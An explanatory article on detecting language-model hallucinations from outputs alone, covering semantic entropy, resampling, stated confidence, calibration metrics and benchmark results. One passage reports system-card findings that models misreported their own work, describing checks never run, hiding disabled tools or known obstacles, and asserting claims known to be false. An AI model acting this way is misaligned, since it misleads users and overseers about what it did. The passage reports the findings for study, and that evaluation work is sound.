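# Hallucination detection without access to the model: what uncertainty scores can tell users about factual reliability

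## What a hallucination detector sees and what it reports

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluently whether or not what they write is true. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. A hallucination detector gives each answer, or each claim within an answer, a score for how likely it is to be false. A company that runs its own model can build a detector that uses the model's internal workings. Most other people see only the output they receive through an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another). For these users, researchers have developed black-box methods, which use only a model's output and not its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its activations (the values it computes while producing an answer). Many of these methods ask the model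 the same question several times and compare the answers.

Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes the kind of error such methods are meant to catch. In April 2026 he asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to summarise a paper he had written with Kirsten Jack in 2018 about using poetry to discuss environmental change with underserved audiences. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poems from workshops with two community groups, in Manchester and Bristol. It did not look at memory and contained no figure of 27%. The summary also misdated the paper to 2019.

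He caught the mistake only because the paper was his. The prose sounded as assured as an abstract, and a precise percentage tends to make a sentence look checked. Any other reader would have had to open the paper to catch it. A black-box detector has only the model's output, so it can detect an error only if the error leaves some trace there, which depends on the kind of error.

### Kinds of false answer

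Suppose Illingworth had asked for the summary twice more, in fresh conversations, and one version had put the memory gain at 40% while the other had mentioned no memory gain. The 27% would then have been a confabulation, an arbitrary hallucination that changes when the model is asked again. Anyone can look for confabulations by checking whether repeated replies disagree.

If every new summary had repeated the 27%, the figure would have been a self-consistent error, a wrong answer that the model gives every time, even if the wording changes. Comparing the replies would show perfect agreement, as it would for a well-known fact. Illingworth does not report asking more than once, and a single answer cannot show whether an error is self-consistent, so his example may or may not be one.

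A model can also copy an error from a document that someone has given it. If a company's support chatbot works from an outdated price list, it will quote the old price on every attempt, and in a narrow sense it has done its job. The reverse also happens: the document is sound and the answer goes beyond it. Illingworth now meets this overclaiming more often than outright invention, for instance when a summary turns a correlation into a cause. He cites a 2025 comparison of 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts behind them. In one part of it, which set summaries from three models beside expert summaries of the same 100 medical articles, the AI versions were nearly five times as likely to contain broad generalisations. A habit that regular will probably survive being asked again, which makes it a poor target for a method that looks for disagreement. Developers draw a similar line: according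 to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company tests factual hallucinations separately from "input hallucinations", which concern the material put in front of the model. (A system card is the report on testing and safety that a developer publishes with a model.)

In deception, unlike hallucination, the model has the correct information available but gives an answer that contradicts or conceals it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests for this separately. One test looks for coding tasks in which the final message misreports what the model did, such as by describing a check that it never ran. Another gives the model a question that would normally need a web search, disables the search tool, and counts how often the final message does not mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed about four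 times as often as GPT-6 Astra on the coding test and ten times as often on the search test. Newer models do not always do better. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), summarising OpenAI's card for the models that followed in November, reports that they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 more often went along with instructions to assert claims it knew to be false, where it judged the harm to be low.

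An uncertainty score is meant to catch confabulation. It is not especially useful for detecting deception, since a model can misreport a fact without being uncertain about it, and it is of little use for self-consistent or copied errors, where the replies agree. It is also well suited to cases where a model confidently states an answer it is unsure about. Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" of this in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5. The wording of such an answer hides the uncertainty, but asking the same question repeatedly may well reveal it.

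### How often models get facts wrong

Court decisions are the most public record of the damage. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, typically citations to nonexistent cases. In late December 2025, Bloomberg Government estimated in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) that the list contained 712 decisions worldwide, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026, the list had grown to 2,184 decisions, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill's company blog.

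The list roughly tripled in under ten months. It counts decisions, and we can't calculate an error rate from it because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI over the same period. Some of the growth may also come from judges checking more carefully. Charlotin leaves out fake citations that no court remarked on, but he includes a few cases where a party alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it. The figure is striking because thousands of invented cases reached a judge even though they are among the easiest hallucinations to expose, since anyone can look up a citation.

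Developers' own figures look far more reassuring, but they are hard to interpret. In its September 2026 launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, checked archived copies of the post and found that the two figures dropped to 2% and 9.4% within hours, then returned to their original values by the next evening. OpenAI told her that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the version of the model and the particular run. Noise of that size is reasonable for a score of 60%, but it is about as large as a rate of 4.2% itself.

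According to the system card, OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, removed identifying details, and ran the new model on them. It then recorded whether the new answer contained any error and whether it repeated the one the user had flagged. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the absolute rates should be much higher than in ordinary use. But the selection may also lower the measured rates, because users flag only the errors they notice, and errors like the 27%, which almost no reader could notice, rarely get into such a collection. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that the card gives "barely any details" of the hallucination evaluation, not even the number of test items.

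The same 4.2% figure appeared in November for an unreleased Google model. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured this rate on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions. It was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The Google and OpenAI figures measure different things. OpenAI counted replies with at least one error in conversations chosen for their difficulty. AA-Omniscience allows a model to decline to answer, and in the benchmark's original 2025 version, the hallucination rate was the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including refusals. A cautious model could therefore score well while leaving many questions unanswered.

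A model's willingness to answer affects these numbers considerably. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains, or withholds an answer it judges too uncertain, less often than Mythos 5 did on factual questions without access to sources. The newer model gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, so its users would see more false statements than before, and its net score was slightly lower.

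Together, the figures suggest that current frontier models answer a small minority of ordinary factual questions wrongly, and a much larger share of hard or obscure ones. Neither developers nor outside testers can tell a user which group the next question belongs to, which is what a detector is meant to estimate.

### What the interface lets through

How much a detector has to work with depends on its access to the model, and there are roughly three levels.

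A researcher with full access to a model's internals can read the activations at every layer and train a separate classifier to recognise the patterns that accompany false answers. This requires the model's weights, which anyone can download for open-weight models but which the developers of Claude, GPT and Gemini do not release.

Some APIs offer an intermediate level of access by returning token probabilities. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and before each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the probability of the whole string is their product, about 0.68. A low product can be a warning sign, but it applies only to one particular wording. "Paris", "It is Paris" and "The capital is Paris" each take a share of the probability although they say the same thing, so a model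 that is certain of the fact can give a low probability to any one sentence that expresses it.

Everybody else has text only. A text-only detector can ask the model how sure it is, check the answer against an outside source, or ask again and compare. Asking again depends on the replies being free to vary, and the setting that governs this is called temperature. Before each token the model computes a raw number $z_i$ for every candidate $i$, and the software converts these numbers into probabilities:

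$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. If only two tokens are plausible, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 when $T$ is 1, lowering $T$ to 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and raising it to 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33. As $T$ approaches zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token. Ten replies at that setting will be nearly identical even if that token was only slightly more likely than the alternative, so a method that counts disagreements between replies will find almost none.

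AI companies have been narrowing this access as they move to reasoning models, which generate a long hidden chain of working before the visible answer. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's API returned token probabilities for older chat models such as GPT-4o. For GPT-5.2, then its newest model, it returned token probabilities and accepted a custom temperature only with reasoning switched off. Anthropic's API returned no token probabilities for Claude, and it accepted custom temperatures, from 0 to 1, only with extended thinking (its reasoning mode) switched off. Google's Vertex AI returned token probabilities for some Gemini models, but Google advised developers to leave Gemini 3 at its default temperature of 1. All three companies have released several generations of models since, and permitted settings differ from model to model, so a developer has to look up the exact model before choosing a method.

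Losing the temperature control matters less than losing the token probabilities. At the default temperature of 1, replies still vary, and a reasoning model's replies can vary more because each attempt can follow a different line of reasoning. No setting restores the token probabilities, though they would arguably be less informative for a reasoning model anyway. Once the hidden reasoning has arrived at "2019", the model will write "2019" in the visible answer with a probability close to 1, even if the reasoning included doubts.

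Someone using a chat app has the least access. The app normally shows neither probabilities nor a temperature setting, and the user can sample another answer only by asking the question again in a new conversation. In the same conversation, the model's input would include its earlier answer, which it may repeat.

### From score to flag

In Illingworth's summary, the model gave the wrong year for the paper, 2019. He did not test what happens when the question is repeated, but suppose a detector asks it ten more times and gets 2018 six times, 2019 three times and 2020 once. If the detector scores an answer by the share of repeats that disagree with it, 2019 gets 0.7.

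To turn the score into advice, somebody has to choose a threshold above which the detector flags an answer. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags 2019, and the app might attach a warning, hold the answer back, or send it for a slower check. If the model had originally given the correct answer, 2018, the same ten repeats would have produced a score of 0.4, and the detector would not have flagged it.

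Shifting the threshold trades one kind of mistake for another. At 0.3 the detector would also flag 2018, a false alarm, since 2018 is correct. At 0.8 it would fail to flag 2019. No setting avoids both mistakes in general, so the choice should depend on the consequences of each. Illingworth estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes about two minutes. Voss mentions two attorneys whom a court fined more than $110,000 over briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. A lawyer facing those stakes should want a low threshold and accept many false alarms. Someone settling a casual argument can set it much higher or do without a detector.

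If all ten repeats had given 2019, the score would have been zero, and the wrong date would have passed at any threshold.

Real detectors refine each step, but they still compare a score with a threshold to decide whether to flag an answer. Many score meanings instead of exact strings, so that "2018" and "published in 2018" count as agreement. The best-known example is semantic entropy, which measures how widely repeated answers spread over different meanings. The 0.7 above means only that seven of ten repeats disagreed, and testing is needed to establish whether it can also be read as a 70% chance that the answer is false.

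### Ranking answers and stating probabilities

Researchers judge a detector on answers that people have already marked right or wrong. The table shows five such answers, with scores from two invented detectors. A score of 0.10 is supposed to mean a 10% chance that the answer is false.

| Answer | Marked as | Detector A | Detector B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | wrong | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | wrong | 0.08 | 0.40 |
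| 3 | right | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 4 | right | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 5 | right | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Two of the five answers are wrong, so the base rate, the share of answers that are wrong before anyone applies a detector, is 40%. The base rate depends on the model and the questions people ask it, not on the detector.

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the share of wrong answers that a detector flags against the share of right answers that it flags, as the threshold is lowered. The area under the curve is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a more suspect score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

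Two wrong and three right answers make six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. Detector A gives the wrong answer the higher score in all six, so its AUROC is 1. If it had scored answer 3 at 0.09 instead of 0.05, it would have put answers 2 and 3 in the wrong order, and its AUROC would have been five sixths, about 0.83. Detector B gives both answers the same score in every pair. A tie counts as half, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

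Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy: of the answers marked 80% likely to be right, 80% should turn out right. Detector A does badly here. Its scores imply that the answers are between 90% and 98% likely to be right, and only 60% of them are. Adding up its scores gives an expected 0.28 errors in the batch, against an actual two. Detector B marks everything as 40% likely to be false, and 40% is false, so on this batch its calibration is perfect, and it is useless for deciding which answer to check. (Five answers are far too few to establish calibration in practice. Researchers gather hundreds or thousands, group them by score, and compare each group's stated confidence with its accuracy.)

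Detector A is more useful than the other detector, provided that someone has looked at labeled examples first. A threshold of 0.06 catches both errors without a false alarm, but a user who has only the scores would probably never find it. Answer 1 has the worst score in the batch, a 10% chance of error, and most people would consider that low enough to use the answer.

With enough marked answers, a developer can convert A's low scores into realistic probabilities without changing their order. A's AUROC would stay at 1, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It would also stay at 1 if the developer multiplied every score by five. A high AUROC therefore shows that a detector can sort answers, but not that users can read its scores as probabilities.

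AUROC also does not depend on the base rate, because it always compares one wrong answer with one right one, however rare wrong answers are. But the base rate affects how many of a detector's flags are false alarms, and a change in it can make a calibrated detector miscalibrated. If detector B moved to a service where 4% of answers are wrong and kept reporting 0.40, it would overstate the risk tenfold, while its AUROC would still be 0.5.

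## The case for measuring disagreement among a model's own answers

The cancer drug sotorasib targets a mutant protein, KRAS G12C. A language model asked for the drug's target may answer KRAS G12C the first time and KRAS G12D, a different mutation, the second time, even though the question is the same. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain confabulation. A reader who knows no biochemistry can't tell which answer is right but can see that the two conflict, and researchers who measure disagreement argue that this conflict is reason enough to distrust the answer.

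Part of the case for measuring disagreement is that incompatible answers can't all be true. In the invented example of repeatedly asking about Illingworth's paper, six replies gave 2018, three gave 2019 and one gave 2020. A user can tell that at least four of the ten were false without looking up the paper.

When a model's training text states a fact often and consistently, the model gives nearly all its probability to one meaning, so repeated samples keep returning it. When the training text barely mentions the fact, the model usually answers anyway. A common explanation, according to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), is that training rewards fluent answers more than declining to answer when appropriate. The model has still learned what sort of answer fits (a protein, a year, a surname), so its probability spreads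 over several plausible candidates, and each sample picks one of them. If a model splits its probability evenly between two candidates, the chance that ten samples all give the same answer is 1 in 512, and it is far smaller with more candidates.

A detector that measures disagreement among a model's own answers needs no reference text or knowledge of the subject. Farquhar and colleagues stress that it also needs no labelled examples of confabulation. A detector trained on labelled examples can fail on new kinds of questions, but a model's answers should still vary when it is guessing about an unfamiliar subject. The method could even help with questions that no human can yet answer.

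### How semantic entropy works

Counting word-for-word matches works when the answer is a year or a multiple-choice letter, but not when it is a sentence. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, which sector of construction includes refineries and power plants. It replied several times, in different words, that they belong to the industrial sector. An entropy measure that ignores meaning counted the different wordings as different answers and wrongly predicted a confabulation. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, did not make this error.

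The calculation has three steps. First, the detector sends the model the same question $M$ times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1.

Next, the detector groups replies that share a meaning. It uses a language model to check whether one reply entails another, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. Two replies go into the same group only if each entails the other. The detector also gives the model the question, because "2018" on its own entails nothing, but as a reply to "When did the paper appear?" it means the same as "The paper appeared in 2018". To save work, the detector compares each new reply with just one member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

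The last step is to measure how widely the replies spread over the groups. If $K$ groups contain $n_1, \dots, n_K$ replies, the discrete semantic entropy is

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{M} \ln \frac{n_k}{M}$$

For the split of six, three and one, this gives

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

The score is in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. Ten identical replies form a single group with a share of 1, and since $\ln 1 = 0$, they score 0.

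This version needs only the text of the replies. If an API returns token probabilities, the detector can instead weight each group by the probabilities of its replies rather than by their number. The two versions converge as the number of samples grows, and Farquhar and colleagues found that they performed about equally well. The table shows the text-only score for a few ways ten replies could divide into groups.

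| Ten replies | Share of the most common answer | Semantic entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the same | 100% | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 90% | 0.33 |
| 5 and 5 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 6, 3 and 1 | 60% | 0.90 |
| All different | 10% | 2.30 |

The even split between two answers scores lower than the 6–3–1 split, even though 2018 has more support than either of those two answers, because entropy rises with the number of different meanings as well as with how evenly the replies divide. A developer whose app always shows the most common answer might reasonably prefer to score that answer by its share of the replies.

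Semantic entropy is also a property of the question, not of any one reply. It estimates whether the model confabulates on that question. The share of disagreeing repeats was 0.7 for 2019 and 0.4 for 2018, but both answers get the same semantic entropy, 0.90, so any threshold that flags the wrong year also flags the right one.

The grouping step can also go wrong. When Llama 2 answered a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital television service with both "on 1 October 1998" and "in 1998", the method put the two answers into separate groups because the first entails the second but the second doesn't entail the first. As a result, it flagged a correct answer. A historian might want those answers kept apart, but most people would not care, so no entailment rule will suit every user.

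A score of zero can also mislead. If a model gives its usual answer 70% of the time, the chance that ten samples all show that answer is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%, so ten identical replies are fairly good evidence against that much variation. But a model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time would still produce ten identical replies in about 35% of trials, so they are poor evidence against a small amount of variation. Even a model that always gives the same answer may be repeating a self-consistent error.

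### The 2024 experiment

Farquhar and three co-authors, all from the University of Oxford, published their test of the method in *Nature* in June 2024. They drew 400 questions from each of five collections, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches, and arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. Six open-weight models answered each question in a single sentence. The models were three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral 7B Instruct, and they ranged from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

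For each question, the researchers took one answer at a temperature of 0.1 as the model's best attempt, and GPT-4 marked it right or wrong against a reference answer. They then drew ten more answers at a temperature of 1, used GPT-3.5 to judge which of them entailed each other, and tested whether the entropy calculated from those judgments predicted GPT-4's mark.

They compared semantic entropy with three other methods. Naive entropy uses token probabilities without grouping answers by meaning. P(True) shows the model its own sampled answers and its best attempt, asks whether that attempt is true, and uses the probability the model gives to "true". The third method trains a classifier on labelled examples to predict errors from the model's activations.

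| Method | Mean AUROC over 30 pairs of model and question set |
| --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Classifier on activations | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. The comparison with naive entropy is the most informative because the two methods differ mainly in the grouping, which alone added about 0.10. The classifier did worse still when the researchers trained it on one question set and tested it on another, which supports their argument against relying on labelled examples.

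The researchers regard these figures as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because the wrong answers also included other kinds of errors that it isn't meant to find. That seems fair. More boldly, they infer that confabulations make up a major share of real errors, because a classifier trained on activations could in principle learn to recognise any kind of error, yet it performed worse than semantic entropy.

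This evidence is weaker than it looks. The classifier learned from only 400 examples per question set and may have lost because it had too little data. The set-up also made confabulation more likely. Some of the question sets come with passages that contain the answers, but the researchers withheld them because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had the passages. A model answering a reading-comprehension question without the text can do little but guess. Users who paste in a document and ask about it will probably see a different mix of errors.

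The paper states that the method "does not guarantee factuality". It does not cover consistent errors learned from false training data, lies told "in pursuit of a reward", or systematic failures of reasoning. The paper also reports that P(True) improved with model size and might become more competitive for very capable models. The largest model in this test was Llama 2 70B, which is far behind anything on sale in 2026, and later re-evaluations have questioned how well AUROC figures of this kind generalize.

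*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a 2025 perspective, goes further than that, calling semantic entropy "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". Only one of the five question sets, on life sciences, comes close to medicine, and its short factual questions are not much like a patient's notes. An AUROC of 0.79 also means that, when a correct answer is paired with an incorrect one, the score ranks them in the wrong order about one time in five. The article also presents the method as one safeguard among several, which is easier to defend.

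### Longer texts

Most replies contain more than one claim, and a paragraph can be right about a person's birthplace and wrong about her career. SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales published in 2023, applies resampling to this problem. It generates several new versions of a passage and scores each sentence of the original by how well the new versions support it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) lists some of the ways it can compare the texts: overlapping runs of words, similarity between numerical representations of the words, and multiple-choice questions generated from the passage.

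Disagreement is harder to interpret in passages than in single answers, because passages can present the same facts in a different order. If a model writes a biography twice, the second sentence may describe the subject's family in one version and her profession in the other. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turned each claim into questions and measured the semantic entropy of the answers.

They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but no extensive coverage online. A model then split these into 150 factual claims, and the researchers marked 45 of them false by hand. For each claim, the detector worked as follows:

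1. A language model wrote six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
2. GPT-4 answered each question three times, in as few words as possible.
3. The detector computed the discrete semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim.
4. It averaged the six entropies to get the score for the claim.

GPT-4 often declined to answer, which the smaller models had rarely done. If more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "not available" or "unknown", the detector set the uncertainty to its maximum. The researchers also relaxed the grouping rule, because the small entailment model they used here missed some true matches. Two answers now belonged together if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. The relaxed rule should also put "in 1998" and "on 1 October 1998" in the same group.

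This text-only version ranked the false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, and better than a variant of P(True). But when the system discarded the most suspect 20% of claims, the rest were slightly more accurate with P(True). The sample contained only 45 false claims, all from one model. The researchers attribute most of the method's errors to the first step, where the generated questions sometimes missed the point of the claim.

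Hallucinations in long text remain hard to detect, even with newer models and detectors. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026; UQ stands for uncertainty quantification) tested detectors on material that included long answers about the world's largest rivers, with about 32 claims in each. One combined detector reached an AUROC of 0.713 on GPT-4o's claims about rivers. GPT-4o's errors on short factual questions were much easier to detect, with an AUROC of up to 0.874.

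### A toolkit from CVS Health

A group at CVS Health, an American pharmacy and health insurance company, ran the experiments on rivers. The group maintains UQLM, a free Python library of many detectors that developers can run instead of writing their own. Bouchard and Chauhan describe its methods and test them on a wider range of questions than the Oxford group used.

Each detector in the library, or scorer, gives an answer a confidence between 0 and 1, where a high score means the answer is probably right. There are three basic types. Consistency scorers send the question to the model again and compare the replies by exact match, by similarity of wording or meaning, or by the estimated probability that two replies do not contradict each other. One consistency scorer uses semantic entropy, which the library converts to a confidence by dividing it by its maximum and subtracting the result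 from 1. The 6–3–1 split, for instance, becomes a confidence of 0.61. Token-probability scorers use the token probabilities of a single answer, such as the lowest one. Judge scorers give a language model the question and answer and prompt it for a rating from 0 to 100.

An ensemble combines scorers through a weighted average. To set the weights, a developer needs a batch of answers that somebody has already graded.

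Bouchard and Chauhan used six question sets, two each with numerical, multiple-choice and open-ended answers. They took 1,000 questions from each set and put them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each model gave one original answer and 15 resampled ones per question, so the study needed 384,000 answers before scoring.

The ensemble had a higher AUROC than any single scorer in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and question set. The best scorer's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.93 across the combinations and was above 0.8 in 19 of them. Without the ensemble, consistency scorers did best in 11 combinations, judges in eight and token probabilities in five. Among the consistency scorers, the two that rely on entailment models (semantic entropy and non-contradiction) usually did best.

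These results support measuring disagreement, but not as the only method. It came first more often than any other single type of scorer, but in fewer than half of the combinations. The ensemble that did best requires somebody to grade answers before it can work, which measuring disagreement alone does not. For the three models whose token probabilities the researchers could obtain, the ensemble could also use those probabilities, so it was not always a black-box method.

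Bouchard and Chauhan also measured how accurate the remaining answers are after a system withholds those with low confidence. Gemini 1.0 Pro got only 15% of the questions right in PopQA, a dataset that includes many obscure entities. Among answers that scored above 0.6 on the best consistency scorer, 69% were right. Even if the filter kept every correct answer, it could have kept at most 22% of all answers, since 15 is 69% of about 22. It therefore left at least 78% of the questions unanswered, which may well be the right behaviour for a model that knows so little about the subject.

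Consistency scorers failed most clearly with Gemini 1.5 Flash on the two multiple-choice sets. The model's resampled answers matched the original 99% and 100% of the time, after rounding, and the scorers had AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.56, about the same as guessing. Yet on one of these sets, a token-probability scorer reached 0.93. The model's probabilities differed between right and wrong answers, but the differences were too small for 15 samples to reveal. If a model gives its chosen letter a probability of 0.99, there is an 86% chance that all 15 samples will show that letter. A detector with access to the probabilities can still rank that answer below one with a probability of 0.9999.

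With a newer model, however, text-only scoring worked better. Chauhan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The best text-only scorer reached 0.85, compared with 0.54 for the best token-probability scorer that used a single answer. For GPT-4o, the two were almost level at 0.84. Unlike GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers. This hidden reasoning may have settled the answer before the visible text began, whereas resampling repeated the reasoning as well. But the study covered models from only two companies, so the difference could have another cause.

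Chauhan and colleagues found that ensembles beat the best single scorer in 30 of 32 settings, which now included code and long answers as well as short ones. About 100 graded answers were enough to achieve some of this gain. They describe text-only ensembles as "nearly as effective as full ensembles", and the average gap in AUROC across the 20 short-answer settings is only about 0.03. The gap is much larger in some settings, such as one set of mathematics problems on which the text-only ensemble reached 0.785 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the full one 0.902. A developer without token probabilities can therefore expect to lose little on most kinds of question, but should test the kinds their application depends on.

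### The cost of asking again

A detector that draws ten samples generates ten answers in addition to the one the user sees. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) note in *UQLM* that text-only consistency scorers work with any model but add delay and generation costs. The developers rate the added cost of these scorers as high and the delay as medium to high on the library's download page, *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*. If an API provides token probabilities, scorers that read them from a single answer add no model calls and almost no delay.

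Comparing the answers also takes computation. With the grouping procedure described above, ten replies require 18 entailment checks if they all agree (nine comparisons, each in two directions) and up to 90 if they all differ (45 comparisons). Long texts require many more answers. The biography method needs 18 new answers per claim, and the 21 biographies averaged about seven claims each, so checking one short biography took nearly 130 answers, plus the calls used to generate the questions.

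Developers can limit the delay by sending the requests at the same time, but this does not reduce the bill. Samples from reasoning models cost more because developers also pay for the hidden reasoning in each one.

The entailment checks are the easier part to run with less computation. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for single sentences, but for the biographies they used a version of DeBERTa, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which they found worked better there. Bouchard and Chauhan used a DeBERTa model throughout.

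Drawing fewer samples saves more, and each further sample adds less than the one before. If a model departs from its usual answer 30% of the time, three samples have a 66% chance of including at least one departure, five have 83% and ten have 97%. Bouchard and Chauhan saw the same diminishing returns in most of their tests. The gain from the first few samples can be large. For GPT-4o on one multiple-choice set, the consistency scorers had AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.57 with a single extra answer, but 0.75 to 0.80 with 15. The code examples on UQLM's page use five samples, which seems a sensible compromise for short answers. It might be worth drawing more when a pharmacy chatbot is asked about doses than when it is asked about opening hours.

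The extra samples can also improve the answer. UQLM has an option that replaces the original reply with one from the largest group. If the model's first reply dated Illingworth's paper to 2019 but six of the ten repeats gave 2018, the app would show 2018.

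## The case for asking the model how sure it is

A detector can ask the model how sure it is instead of drawing ten more answers. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the model answer 200 multiple-choice questions and give, with each answer, a probability from 0 to 100 that it was right. A detector can subtract this number, the model's stated confidence, from 100 to get an uncertainty score, then compare that score with a threshold.

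The main argument for asking is that a model has evidence about its own knowledge that an outside observer lacks. For example, in Bouchard and Chauhan's tests, Gemini 1.5 Flash's token probabilities contained information about its errors that resampling missed. A reasoning model's hidden reasoning may also include doubts that don't appear in the visible answer. That reasoning is still part of the model's input when it writes its confidence score, so the score can reflect those doubts. In principle, a model could report low confidence even in a wrong guess that it repeats every time.

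Asking the model for its confidence also adds only a few tokens to the reply, whereas semantic entropy needs ten more replies and a second model to compare them. A chat user can include the request in the original question and can understand "70% sure" without knowing what entropy is.

Judging its own limits can also be easier for a model than answering the question. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can decline a question in that language, while a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate its confidence.

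### Ways of asking

Suppose a model dates Illingworth's 2018 paper to 2019. The table shows three common ways of asking for its confidence, with invented replies.

| Request | Reply | Confidence in 2019 | Detector's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reason first, then give one number | 2019, 70% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| List several candidates with probabilities | 2019, 50%; 2018, 35%; 2020, 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
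| Answer in ordinary prose | "It probably appeared in 2019" | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Asking for a single number is simplest. Listing candidates makes the model produce other possible answers before it gives a final one, and it shows the user that 2018 is the main alternative. The user can also check that the probabilities add up to no more than 100%.

Hedges such as "probably" suit longer replies, where a percentage after every claim would be tiresome, but a developer has to convert them into numbers. The 0.65 above would come from grading earlier answers containing "probably" and finding 65% of them right. Without those grades, the developer has to pick a figure by convention, and readers may take the word to mean a different probability.

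With a threshold of 0.4, the detector would flag 2019 only if it had asked for candidates. A developer who changes the wording of the request should therefore set the threshold again.

### How well calibrated current models are

Early results were discouraging. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, a 2024 conference paper by Miao Xiong and others found that models' stated confidence was often too high, although calibration tended to improve as models became more capable.

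Token probabilities, however, may be less well calibrated than the model's stated confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compares the two for 554 placements that GPT-4.1 made in a task with images. The model got 53% of them right. Its stated confidence averaged 55%, while its token probabilities averaged 97%. The two signals ranked right placements above wrong ones about equally well, with mediocre AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.64.

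Calibration appeared to be improving by April 2025. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that these two reasoning models had much lower calibration errors than their predecessors on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts.

*ConfidenceBench* scored 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better. Someone guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% would average 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question, who scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, even though it was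 one of Google's newest models in the test.

The Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, so a model can improve it just by knowing more. Expected calibration error isolates the first. Researchers sort answers into bands by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\bigr|$$

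Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, used this measure on 19 language models. The models labelled texts, for instance by ideology or emotion, and each prompt ended with a request for a confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives median results across 15 tasks for some of the models.

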